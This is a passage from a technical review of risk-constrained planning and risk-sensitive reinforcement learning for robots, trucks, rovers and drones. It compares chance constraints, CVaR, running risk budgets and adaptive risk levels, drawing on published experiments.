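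Even zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of 3%. The learned risk estimates are also unreliable on their own. When the planner looked one step ahead and took the action with the lowest predicted risk, it failed in 80% of the runs on the first task. On the carbon storage task, it never failed but earned no reward.

### A limit on every future belief

Execution risk is an average over the observations the agent might receive, so it can be acceptable even when one of those observations would leave the agent very likely to fail. Zhitnikov and Indelman give an example in which the agent must be safe with probability at least 0.7. Three observations are equally likely, and the agent's probability of being safe after each is 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The average is 0.7, so the action meets the requirement, even though the agent has a one in three chance of receiving the observation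 that leaves it with a 0.9 chance of failing.

They propose constraining the beliefs themselves. With probability at least 1 − ε over future observations, the agent's probability of being safe must be at least q at every step. If ε is zero, every belief must meet this threshold, and the example fails when q is 0.7. Setting ε to zero also simplifies pruning, because the planner can discard an action as soon as one sampled observation leads to a belief whose probability of safety is below q. Any action that remains has met the threshold for all the observations sampled.

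In a simulated test of the new constraint, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. It planned and acted 21 times in each of 50 trials. With a required safety of 0.9 and planning one step ahead, the robot collided in 2 trials under the new constraint and 19 under an ordinary chance constraint. Its caution under the new constraint somewhat reduced its reward. Most of the difference between the two constraints disappeared when the robot planned two steps ahead. With a required safety of 0.7, the new constraint led to 12 collisions, and two versions of the chance constraint led to 13 and 11.

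The new constraint was still faster to compute. With a chance constraint, the planner has to track two sets of beliefs, because it computes the constraint from beliefs that assume survival and the expected reward from beliefs that don't. In the two-step test with a required safety of 0.9, planning took a total of 360 seconds with the new constraint and 1,899 seconds with the more exact version of the chance constraint.

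Zhitnikov and Indelman also see it as an advantage that their constraint doesn't get stricter as the plan gets longer. To survive 20 steps with probability 0.9, an agent needs an average safety of about 99.5% per step, but their constraint requires only 90% at each. This is a serious weakness for a risk budget. On the weak floor, no step carries more than a 10% risk, so the crossing can meet the 90% requirement at every step even though its total risk is 49%. A designer who wants to limit both the total risk and the risk at the worst belief would need both constraints.

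### Assuming the worst about the present state

Under the constraints above, every state is either safe or unsafe, and all failures count equally. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) also account for the size of the loss. At each step, their planner replaces the average cost over the belief with the CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of the states the agent might be in. It then minimises the expected total of these costs over the plan.

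Suppose a robot believes there is a 0.05 probability that it is near an edge. Moving forward carries a penalty of 100 if it is near the edge and no penalty otherwise, so the average penalty is 5. At a risk level of 10%, the planner averages over only the worst 10% of cases. Half of those are near the edge, so the planner uses a penalty of 50. An observation that ruled out the edge would reduce the penalty to zero, so the planner has a reason to look before moving.

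Earlier methods apply CVaR to different quantities. One approach applies it to the total cost of the task, which requires tracking the full distribution of that cost. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) applies it at each step to the value of the beliefs the agent might hold next. This planner focuses on the worst of those beliefs but still averages over the possible current states. In benchmark tests, it reduced the worst losses compared with ordinary planners.

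Pariente and Indelman's version is easier to use because an existing planner needs only a new way of calculating costs. Its error bounds are also tighter. The iterated method's bound grows by a factor of 1/α at each step, so at a risk level of α = 10%, five steps multiply it by 100,000. In Pariente and Indelman's version, the factor appears only once, so it stays at 10 and applies only to the error from representing the belief by samples.

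Neither method imposes a risk budget. The planner minimises total cost, so it can still choose a dangerous step if that lowers other costs enough, and the result doesn't show how likely the agent is to fail. A designer who needs to limit that probability still has to estimate execution risk.

### Risks too rare for the samples

All these estimates depend on how the agent stores its belief. In all but small problems, the agent can't list every state, so it often uses a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of sampled states called particles. The filter moves each particle according to the model and gives more weight to those that fit the latest observation. Moss and colleagues used 500 particles in the task with the light, and Zhitnikov and Indelman used 100 or 150 in theirs.

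With 500 equally weighted particles, the smallest nonzero risk an agent can estimate is 1 in 500, or 0.2%. Suppose the true chance of being in a dangerous state is one in a million. About 1,999 times out of 2,000, none of the particles will be in such a state, and the agent will estimate the risk as zero. The rest of the time it will estimate at least 0.2%, which is 2,000 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but each one is too far from the true risk to be useful.

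More samples help only slowly. A 95% chance of including even one dangerous state requires about three million samples, and estimating the risk to within about 10% requires about a hundred million. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, face a similar limit with conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound on the next one. To guarantee a failure probability of at most x, they need at least (1 − x)/x samples. With 500 samples, the best guarantee is about 0.2%, and guaranteeing one in a million takes 999,999.

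Pariente and Indelman's guarantee similarly requires the particles to reproduce the distribution of costs with an error smaller than the risk level α. Even with 500 independent, equally weighted particles, the standard bound on this error is about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is small enough for a risk level of 10% but not for 5%.

Assuming that the agent survives makes the shortage of particles worse, because the planner discards the ones that failed. Zhitnikov and Indelman copy the remaining particles to restore the original number, which keeps the filter running but adds no information about states that the remaining particles don't cover. If every particle is inside an obstacle, the planner has no safe belief to plan from.

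One way to address the problem is importance sampling, in which the planner draws many particles from the dangerous states and gives each a very small weight to compensate. If 250 of the 500 particles represent a danger with a total probability of one in a million, each has a weight of four in a billion, and the agent can track how observations raise or lower that risk. But the designers have to know which states are dangerous and roughly how likely they are. A learned predictor like ConstrainedZero's has the same requirement, because a one-in-a-million failure would almost never occur in its training runs unless someone made the simulator produce it.

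## What should happen to the budget as the agent acts and learns?

Execution risk changes with every action and observation, so designers also need a rule for how the limit applies during a task. Giving every new plan the full limit fails because small risks add up to a large one. Checking the limit only at the start also fails, because the agent may later take an action whose estimated risk is far above the limit.

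### A fresh limit for every plan

Computing a complete policy for a long task usually takes too long, so many robots use replanning (receding-horizon control). They plan a few steps ahead, carry out the first step, observe the result and plan again. Huang and colleagues, who gave a self-driving truck its dynamic risk budget, use a racetrack example to show how replanning can break a limit.

Suppose a track has two sharp curves, and the total chance of a crash may not exceed 10%. Driving at 70 mph is safe on both curves. Taking the first at 100 mph carries a 10% chance of a crash, and so does taking the second at 90 mph. The fastest plan within the limit is to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner replans with a new 10% limit and chooses 90 mph for the second. The total chance of a crash is then 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%. Each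 plan met the limit when it was made, but the second plan removed the slow driving on the second curve that had kept the total at 10%.

Scaling each plan's risk limit to its length doesn't keep the total risk within the overall limit. Suppose the overall limit is α over T steps and the planner looks N steps ahead, so each plan gets a proportional share of αN/T. A plan can put its whole share on its first step, which is the only step the robot carries out before planning again. After T plans, the risks can add up to αN, or N times the limit. With a 1% limit over 100 steps and a planner that looks 10 steps ahead, each plan may take a risk of 0.1%, and the total can approach 10%.

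Giving each plan only α/T would prevent the overrun, but it would also stop the planner from putting more risk on the one step that needs it. Allowing that flexibility was the reason for using a joint limit.

### Subtracting the risk of each action

Huang and colleagues first state the limit in a form that suits tasks of any length. Their interval risk bound requires that, for every number of steps T,

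P(collision by step T) ≤ ρ₀ + δT

Here ρ₀ is a fixed amount of risk and δ is an allowance for each step. A single delivery might have a ρ₀ of 1% and a δ of zero. For a truck that works all year, designers might set ρ₀ to zero and choose δ to meet a target risk per million steps.

Their planner, Risk-Budget receding-horizon control, keeps a running budget ρ that starts at ρ₀. At each step it does the following:

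1. Look for the cheapest plan whose total risk fits within ρ. The risk of each planned step is the chance of a collision at that step plus the chance of a collision during an emergency stop that begins there.
2. If such a plan exists, subtract both risks for its first step from ρ, and carry out that step.
3. If no such plan exists, brake, or stay put if the truck has already stopped.
4. Add δ to the budget and update the belief.

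Suppose the budget is 1%, with no per-step allowance. The next action carries a 0.2% chance of a collision, and an emergency stop after it, the truck's contingency plan, would add another 0.1%. The planner subtracts both from the budget, leaving 0.7%. Because it subtracts the risk of the stop in advance, the truck can always brake without exceeding the budget.

The planner does not restore used risk budget if the truck never needs the stop or if a risky action turns out well. On the racetrack, the first curve uses up the 10%, so the driver has to take the second at 70 mph. If the planner restored the 10% after a safe first curve, the total risk over both curves would again be 19%. Whether past risk should count at all is a question about rational choice, discussed later.

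The proof that the bound holds works backwards from the end of the task. Suppose the planner finds a plan at step k with budget ρ. Its first action has a chance c of a collision at the next step, and a chance of at most s of a collision during an emergency stop after that. The planner subtracts both, leaving ρ − c − s. The truck can now collide in three ways:

- at the next step, with probability c;
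- during an emergency stop, if the planner finds no new plan, with probability at most s;
- after the planner next finds a plan.

If the bound holds from that later point on, the third probability is at most the budget at that point plus the remaining allowances. The budget does not decrease during a stop, so this sum is ρ − c − s + δ(T − k). When the three probabilities are added, c and s cancel, and the total is at most ρ + δ(T − k). The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the start, where it gives a bound of ρ₀ + δT.

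The proof assumes that a plan exists at the start, that forecasts of how other vehicles move are correct, and that the brakes always bring the truck to a halt. For the first step and the stop after it, the planner must also use a cautious forecast that assumes no new observations. It can use rougher and more optimistic forecasts for later steps because it will replan them before the truck reaches them. Huang and colleagues define a stationary truck as safe, so if another vehicle drives into it, the collision uses none of the budget.

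### Tests with trucks

In their first simulation, a bus-sized vehicle crossed a junction in a trailer yard while another turned left in front of it. The limit on the chance of a collision was 1%, and each planner made 1,000 trips.

| Planner | Collision rate | Navigation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never replans | 0.007 | 24.68 |
| Replans with a fresh limit | 0.001 | 24.18 |
| Replans with a fresh limit and optimistic forecasts | 0.015 | 23.87 |
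| Replans with a running budget | 0.010 | 24.02 |

With the running budget, the planner had ten collisions in 1,000 trips, exactly the 1% limit, and Huang and colleagues conclude that only the optimistic planner exceeded it. There were too few collisions to be sure that the running budget kept to the limit or that the optimistic planner broke it. Ten collisions in 1,000 trips are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and a planner with a true rate of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions about one time in twelve.

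The planner with a fresh limit, which fails on the racetrack, had the fewest collisions. Huang and colleagues explain that this scenario has only one risky event, so the planner could not use its limit a second time. That planner also overestimates the danger because it assumes it will observe nothing more on the way. The test therefore shows that a running budget can be less cautious, but it doesn't reproduce the failure that the budget is meant to prevent.

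In the second, harder scenario, an articulated truck had to turn left behind one truck while another approached, which would turn right with probability 0.7 and otherwise go straight. The limit was one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate to roughly one collision per year of operation, about the rate of human drivers in trailer yards. The running budget cut the navigation cost by 9.6% compared with a fresh limit. No planner had a collision in 1,000 trips.

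That clean record says very little about a limit of one in a million. Like the thousand safe left turns in the earlier driving test, it rules out only rates above about 0.3%, which here is 3,000 times the limit. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of n trips without a collision is (1 − p)^n, so confirming a limit p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p trips without a failure:

| Limit | Failure-free trips needed |
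|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

A single collision would raise the last figure to about 4.7 million. At 25 seconds per trip, the planning horizon in these tests, three million trips would take more than two years of continuous driving. Huang and colleagues chose the 1% limit in their first scenario because they could measure it in a reasonable number of trials.

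A simulator can run that many trips, but it tests the planner only against the simulator's own assumptions. In the first scenario, the simulator drew the other vehicle's movements from the same model that the planners used to predict them, so more such trips would not reveal an error in that model.

Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real 12-tonne truck in a trailer yard. The planner updated its plan 20 times a second as the truck turned right into an aisle, while an oncoming truck might go straight or turn across its path. All the obstacles were virtual for safety. The truck made the turn and stayed within its risk budget, using most of it at the turning point when the other truck turned. This result relies on the planner's own risk estimates, since a few runs are not enough to measure a collision rate near one in 100,000.

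An allowance can also build up quickly. In this run, the fixed part was one in 100,000 and the allowance was one in a million per step. If the truck adds that allowance every time it replans, as the algorithm specifies, the bound reaches about 7% after an hour of driving.

### A limit checked only at the start

The second failure needs no replanning. Ho and colleagues show it with the cave rover described earlier, which has an expected-cost limit of 5. In their simplified version, the rover can take tunnel B straight away, for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 5. Or it can drive up to tunnel A, which is worth 12 but has a 50% chance of rocks, at a cost of 10. A sensor reading on the way changes those odds:

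| Reading | Chance of the reading | Belief that A is rocky | Expected cost of entering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rocky" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| "Clear" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |

Always entering tunnel A, whatever the reading, has an expected cost of 5, the average of 8 and 2. This policy meets the limit and earns 12, so it is the best one. But on half of its trips, the reading indicates that the tunnel is probably rocky and the rover drives in anyway, at an expected cost of 8, even though it could still choose an action that keeps to the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The fault, they stress, lies in how the problem is stated, so a better algorithm would only find the same policy faster.

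Replanning stops the rover from entering tunnel A after a reading of "rocky", but the trip there is wasted. The rover drives up to the tunnel because its first plan was to enter whatever the reading. After reading "rocky", it plans again, finds that entering would now break the limit, and takes a poorer option. In simulation, the replanning rover earned 6.1 on average, but it could have earned 10 by taking tunnel B at the start.

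### A bound for every history

The repair is to apply a limit after every history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations that can occur under the policy. Ho and colleagues call the resulting model a recursively constrained POMDP. The agent carries a remaining bound d, which starts at the original limit. After each action it becomes

d_new = (d − C(b, a)) / γ

where C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a at belief b, and γ is the discount factor. The expected cost of everything still to come may never exceed d. Dividing by γ is needed because a discounted total gives less weight to later costs. With a discount of 0.9, a bound of 5 and an expected cost of 1 now, the bound for the rest of the task is 4/0.9, or about 4.4.

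In the rover example there is no discount and approaching tunnel A adds no cost, so the bound is still 5 when the rover gets its reading. Entering the tunnel after a "rocky" reading would incur a cost of 8, which exceeds the bound and rules out any policy that does so. The best remaining policy is to take tunnel B at the start for a reward of 10.

The update subtracts the expected cost at the time of the action. Crossing ground that is 20% likely to be rocky lowers the bound by 2, whether or not the rover hits a rock. The rover can therefore still suffer damage of 10, but only because it couldn't tell where the rocks were. A worst-case limit would forbid any tunnel that might contain a rock, which Ho and colleagues consider too cautious for an agent that is always somewhat unsure.

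The new rule also removes the need for random choices. Under a limit checked only at the start, the best policy may have to choose at random between a plan that breaks the limit and one that stays well below it. Under the new rule, every action the agent might randomly choose must meet the limit by itself, so the agent can just take the best one. The rest of an optimal plan also stays optimal as the agent carries it out, so replanning no longer contradicts the original plan.

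To follow the rule, an agent has to remember its remaining budget as well as its belief. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this with a small example. Suppose the budget is 1, and an agent can reach the same place by a route that uses none of it or by one that uses all of it. A risky action there uses another 1. Only an agent that took the first route may take that action, even though agents from both routes now face exactly the same situation. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same update for agents that learn from recorded data, and shows that a policy that respects the remaining budget also meets the original limit.

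### What the bound costs in reward

Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that checks the limit only at the start. In the rock sampling tasks, a rover collects samples on grids of increasing size. A run counts as a violation if the remaining bound ever falls below zero.

| Task | Reward, limit at start only | Violations | Reward, remaining bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
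| Three tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |
| Rock sampling, small | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |

The algorithm with the remaining bound had no violations. The loss of reward ranged from 2% to almost 40%. The first algorithm was not required to meet a bound after every history, so its violation rates show only how often the problem arises without that requirement.

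Part of the lost reward may come from the search rather than the rule. The new algorithm builds a tree in which every point has its own belief and remaining bound, so it cannot reuse results as freely as older methods. When Ho and colleagues raised the bound so far that it no longer mattered, their algorithm still found a policy with a value of only 15.3 on the medium rock-sampling task after 1,000 seconds, while the older one reached 24.0. The new algorithm may also never finish on some problems.

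The more recent *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) doesn't keep a running total. It gives each state its own limit on the expected cost from then on, which applies however the agent got there. If a rover has already used 3 of its budget of 5, Ho and colleagues' model leaves it 2. Gan and Mandal's model would still let it plan for an expected cost of 5 if that is the limit for its current state. The original limit still holds because the policy must also meet it at the start.

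The agent still needs memory. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy that depends only on the current state is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist. Policies that use the history are easier to compute. For each state, their algorithm computes the achievable combinations of future reward and future cost. The agent aims for one of these combinations and receives a new target after each step. That target is all it needs to remember about the past. The resulting policy can exceed each limit by a small amount that the designers choose. The model assumes that the agent sees the state, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of kinds of cost.

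If the agent discarded its target and solved the problem again from its current state, the racetrack failure would return. After the first curve, the target would allow no further risk, but the limit for the second curve, taken alone, would allow 10%.

### After bad luck

A risk limit that must hold after every history can be impossible to meet. If some observation would leave the agent with no acceptable option, the planner has to avoid every path that could lead to it, however unlikely. Suppose a drone flies in wind where gusts have no maximum strength. A strong enough gust could always push it to a place from which it will probably crash, so no plan meets the risk limit.

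Huang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the risk of an emergency stop in advance, which works for a truck because a truck can stop. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, let the limit move with the agent's luck. At each step, they compare the new plan with the old one from the state the agent has actually reached:

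safety of new plan ≥ g × safety of old plan

Safety is the probability of getting through the rest of the mission, and g is a factor between 0 and 1. The planner can always find an acceptable plan, because the old one qualifies. The chance of completing the whole mission is at least the safety of the first plan multiplied by the value of g used at each replanning. If the first plan is 95% safe and the drone replans ten times with g = 0.995, the mission is still at least 90% safe.

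With a factor of 1, this rule solves the racetrack problem. After the first curve, the old plan is to drive at 70 mph, which is perfectly safe, so the new plan must be perfectly safe too. But the rule would not stop the cave rover from entering the tunnel after a reading of "rocky", because the old plan enters it too and the new plan is therefore no worse. Similarly, if a gust reduces the old plan's safety to 60%, the drone may continue at 60% even when a safer plan exists. Wang and Gros show that remaining safety keeps to the required level on average over many missions, but safety can still fall below that level in a single mission, as it does after the gust.

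Recent work on replanning extends this idea of keeping the old plan as a fallback. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) takes the previous policy, fills in the disturbance that occurred, and proves that the result always meets the constraints at the next step and that the chance constraints hold for the path the system actually follows. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) gives a similar proof for linear systems whose constraints use a risk measure. That proof depends on splitting the state into a planned part and a random part that the controls cannot affect, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent whose actions change how much uncertainty it faces.

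*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) plans a fallback path alongside the main one and proves that a safe fallback remains available whenever the vehicle later replans. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) decides when to switch controllers by counting risk over a finite window. The window lets the vehicle tolerate an occasional poor control action, for instance when the onboard computer runs out of time.

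### When failing is cheap

An agent may also use up its risk budget on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) simulates a delivery robot that must reach its target with a probability of at least 60% while using as little energy as possible. The standard method minimises average energy use across all runs, including failed ones. Since a robot that stays near the start uses almost no energy, the best policy is to give up on roughly 40% of deliveries and take a long, safe route on the rest. In the simplest environment, average energy use is 0.96 for failed runs and 16.38 for successful ones.

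Schmid and colleagues argue that the cost of a failed run is often irrelevant. An airline doesn't save money on fuel when a plane crashes. They therefore minimise only the cost of successful runs. With the same 60% target, the robot now fails only when it takes a short cut past an obstacle and goes wrong, and its successful runs become cheaper:

| Environment | Successful runs, standard method | Successful runs, new method |
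|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a narrow slit | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Scattered obstacles | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Average energy use over all runs rose in every environment because failed runs now use energy too. In the simplest environment, it rose from 9.84 to 12.53, while energy use per successful delivery fell by only 0.15. The method therefore makes sense only if the energy used in failed runs doesn't matter.

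If only failed runs were ignored, the robot could crash to keep a run that had used too much energy out of the total. Schmid and colleagues therefore also leave out successful runs that use too much energy, and don't count them towards the 60%, so the robot gains nothing by crashing during them. To apply this rule, the controller has to track the energy the robot has used so far.

Applying a 40% limit on the chance of failure after every step would also stop the robot from giving up, since a robot that plans to stay at the start is certain to fail. But the simulated robot's movements include random errors with no upper bound, so it could have the same problem as the drone in the wind.

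## How do learning agents adjust their caution to the situation?

The planners described so far start from a model of the world, which covers things like the strength of gusts or the accuracy of a sensor. Often nobody has such a model, and the agent has to learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It tries to maximise its return, which is the total of all future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. Many methods keep an estimate of the average return for every state and action. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the estimated return of the best next action. Now and then the agent takes a random action, because it can't learn about actions it never tries.

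### Learning the whole spread of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of the return instead of only its average. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a neural network that outputs K numbers for each action. With K = 10, these are the levels that 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% of returns fall below. To learn the 5% level, the basic method raises its estimate a little whenever a return is above it and lowers it 19 times as much whenever a return is below it, so the estimate settles where 5% of returns are lower.

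The agent can then choose how cautious to be when it acts. Suppose a robot has ten such estimates for each of two routes. The short route has one estimate of −40 and nine of 20, while all ten for the long route are 10. The short route has the higher average, 14 against 10, so a robot that goes by the average takes it. At a risk level of 50%, the robot averages only the lowest five estimates for each route. That gives 8 for the short route and 10 for the long one, so it takes the long one. Changing the risk level doesn't require retraining the network.

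The estimates depend on how the agent will act later. Standard training calculates them as if the agent will always take the action with the best average outcome, so they are slightly wrong for an agent that attends to its worst outcomes. A related problem, Zhang and colleagues point out, is that agents usually train at one risk level for a whole episode, so they get little practice at changing it partway through.

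### A fixed goal with changing caution

An agent should vary its risk level even if its goal never changes. Suppose the goal is to make the worst 5% of outcomes, judged from the start, as good as possible. The first step leads to branch A or branch B with equal probability, and all of the worst 5% lie in A. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 go to A, including the 50 worst, so once in A the agent should focus on the worst 10% of the outcomes still possible. In B it can ignore the worst outcomes, as long as nothing it does there could turn out as badly as the worst runs in A.

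The agent thus becomes less cautious in the worse branch, because keeping to 5% in A would make it focus on 25 runs when its goal concerns 50. If every outcome still possible belongs to the worst 5%, the level reaches 100% and the agent judges actions by their average outcome.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, built an algorithm on this idea. The agent carries a running risk level y along with the state, and updates it after each step:

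y_new = y × ξ(s')

Here ξ(s') is the frequency of the new state s' among the worst outcomes divided by its frequency among all outcomes. Branch A accounts for half of all runs and all of the worst ones, so its ξ is 2. Branch B accounts for none of the worst runs, so its ξ is 0.

Chow and colleagues show that these multipliers work like a budget. A policy's CVaR equals its average cost when an imagined opponent changes the model's probabilities. The opponent may multiply the probability of any transition, as long as the product of the multipliers along a path never exceeds 1/y, where y is the risk level. At a risk level of 5% that limit is 20, so the opponent can double the probability of bad events four times (a factor of 16) but not five (32). Branch A uses up a factor of 2, which leaves the opponent a factor of 10 and makes the risk level 10%. An agent that reset the risk level to 5% at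 every step would be guarding against an opponent whose limit returned to 20 each time.

This result is also a reason to use CVaR when the model is uncertain, since a policy with a low CVaR is protected against a limited amount of model error.

### Where the running risk level fails

The algorithm was supposed to find the best action for every state and every running level, so that a single solution would work for all starting levels. In 2023, Hau and colleagues published an example in which it returns an inferior policy. Godbout and Durand explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025).

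In a small example of the fault, an agent must minimise its average loss over the worst half of outcomes. A fair coin puts it in room A or room B. In B it always loses 30. In A it can accept a sure loss of 50, or toss a second fair coin and lose either 80 or nothing. The sure loss is better, because the worst half is then everything that happens in A, and the average is 50. If the agent gambles, the worst half is the 25% of cases where it loses 80 and half of the cases in B, where it loses 30, so the average is 55.

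The algorithm first finds the best action in A for each running level. The sure loss is 50 at any level. The gamble's CVaR falls as the level rises, and drops below 50 once the level passes 80%. Next, the algorithm finds the most harmful way to divide the worst half between A and B, assuming the agent takes the best action for each division. That division puts 80% of the worst half in A and 20% in B, which gives 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46.

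No policy achieves 46, because the agent has to commit to an action in A, and that action determines which outcomes are the worst. At a running level of 80%, the two actions also tie, so the algorithm may choose the gamble and end up with 55.

Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated result is always either correct or too optimistic. They also prove that no algorithm could find one policy for all starting levels. In Hau and colleagues' example, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all bring the agent to the same state with a running level of 50%, but each requires a different action there.

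The update rule is still correct for evaluating a policy that ignores the running level, and the connection with model errors doesn't depend on the faulty algorithm. An older method by Bäuerle and Ott also avoids the fault. It uses the formula for CVaR given earlier, the minimum over z of z + E[max(0, L − z)]/β. For a fixed z, the agent only has to minimise the expected loss above z, so it only has to remember how much of z is left. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), which builds on this method, treats the state and the amount left as all the history the agent needs. However, someone has to search for the right starting z, and the resulting policy suits only one risk level. Godbout and Durand recommend accepting that and training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

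### The remaining budget as an input

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same device to a limit on total cost by adding the remaining share of the budget to the state that the policy receives. The policy can then learn to take a risky action when the budget is nearly full and avoid it when little is left. After each step, Sauté RL updates this share with the rule that Ho and colleagues use for the cave rover's remaining bound, but subtracts the actual cost instead of the expected cost. If the share falls below zero, training replaces the reward with a large penalty. Since only the inputs and rewards change, developers can keep their existing learning algorithm.

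Under Sauté RL, a rover that crosses rocky ground without damage therefore keeps its whole budget. The limit is also stricter, because it applies to every run. But the agent has to observe its costs. A rover that can't detect wheel damage can't calculate how much budget it has left, although it can always calculate an expected cost from its belief.

Like the limit for the drone in the wind, a limit on every run can be impossible to meet. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability of overspending instead. Their agent also keeps track of its remaining budget, and it has to learn from samples how the world responds to its actions. The method works in three steps:

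1. For every state and action, collect samples of what happens next, and list all the transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with them.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the chance that the budget runs out, for each state, remaining budget and time. At every step, use the most dangerous probabilities on the list. Round the starting budget down and each cost up.
3. Among the policies for which this chance is within the limit, choose the one with the best estimated return.

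The figure from the second step is the "certificate". It can overstate the danger but, with high probability, does not understate it. This guarantee holds for all candidate policies at once, so the learner can compare many policies without collecting new samples for each. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so certifying policies half as far from the limit takes about four times as many samples.

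Lu and Yi tested the certificate method on a battery in a simulated 14-node power grid. The chance that line overloads exceeded a permitted total had to be at most 15%. They compared it with a method that limits the average overload. To guarantee the same 15%, that method must keep the average below 15% of the permitted total, a much stricter requirement. The average-limit method found no acceptable policy with up to 10,000 samples for each state and action. The certificate method found one in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples, and found the best possible one in all 60 trials with 5,000. Its main advantage was needing less data, since the best policy's return was only 0.2% above what the average limit eventually allows.

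If no policy passes the test, the method returns the problem as unresolved, which a designer could use to trigger a contingency plan. The guarantee assumes that the agent sees the state and that the learner can sample any state and action, including dangerous ones, which in practice requires a simulator. The guarantee also assumes a planner that can solve the constrained problem, which may take a very long time.

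### Letting a signal set the risk level

In all these methods, a designer fixes the starting level or the limit. Schubert and colleagues argue that nobody can choose a good fixed level in advance. They trained an agent to cross a small grid with lava in a light south wind, then changed the wind. The agent failed least often at the 10% level in a north wind and at the 90% level in an east wind. This is weak evidence because the differences could be due to chance. They ran 100 episodes per level, and failure rates in the east wind ranged from 34% to 49%, which is about the spread expected from ten equally good levels.

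Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA) lowers the risk level in unfamiliar states. It measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the states the robot visits. Its predictions are good for states the robot has visited often and poor for new ones, so ARA uses the size of the prediction error to measure unfamiliarity.

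The sevenfold reduction in failures comes from a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk over obstacles. By the end of training, ARA's robot fell about a quarter as often as one that ignored risk, and up to seven times less often than robots with fixed risk levels of 25%, 50% or 75%. By these figures, at least one of the fixed levels led to more falls than ignoring risk. The fixed levels of 50% and 75% earned higher rewards than ARA on this task.

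In a second test, the researchers varied friction and body weight by up to 20% between episodes. ARA earned at least 14% more than every alternative with a four-legged robot, but only about as much as the best fixed level with a one-legged hopping robot. The fixed level of 25% did relatively well with the four-legged robot and badly with the hopping robot, and the level of 75% did the reverse.

Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted the risk level of a nano-drone, a very small drone that senses only part of its surroundings. The drone adjusts its risk level when the spread of the lower half of its predicted returns grows or shrinks. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies a different method to the same navigation task. It trains several networks from different starting points and uses the disagreement among them to measure the agent's epistemic uncertainty. For each state and action, the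 agent applies CVaR to this disagreement at the risk level where the estimated risk has changed least over the training so far.

Wu and colleagues ran 500 test flights with each method at each number of obstacles. The figures are the percentages of flights that reached the target and that ended in a collision. The TOP method switches between optimistic and pessimistic settings based on the rewards each has produced.

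| Method | 2 obstacles | 6 obstacles | 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caution (level 100%) | 88 / 4 | 74 / 10 | 52 / 25 |
| Fixed level of 50% | 88 / 5 | 70 / 15 | 48 / 32 |
| Liu and colleagues | 84 / 9 | 73 / 15 | 54 / 25 |
| TOP | 90 / 1 | 78 / 5 | 60 / 26 |
| DRL-ORA | 92 / 6 | 81 / 13 | 64 / 28 |

DRL-ORA reached the target most often, but it didn't make the drone safer. With 12 obstacles, the drone collided about as often as it did without caution. It arrived more often because fewer flights ended with neither a collision nor an arrival (8%, down from 23%). With 6 obstacles, TOP had fewer than half as many collisions as DRL-ORA. The drone's score also includes points for arriving and a penalty for time, so reducing the risk of a low score doesn't necessarily reduce collisions. A designer who specifically wants fewer collisions would have to limit them separately.

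Zhang and colleagues object to using such signals when the agent sees only part of its situation. Two places can look the same but have different currents or winds, so no rule that sets the risk level from what the agent observes at that moment can be right in both. Their own method does not fix a risk level. During training, it puts random weights on the different parts of the return distribution, and these weights gradually become equal. When the trained agent acts, it considers a range of weightings, which someone still has to choose, and judges each action by the least favourable one. They report fewer collisions and more completed tasks in simulations with several kinds of vehicle.

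### A moving target for the learner

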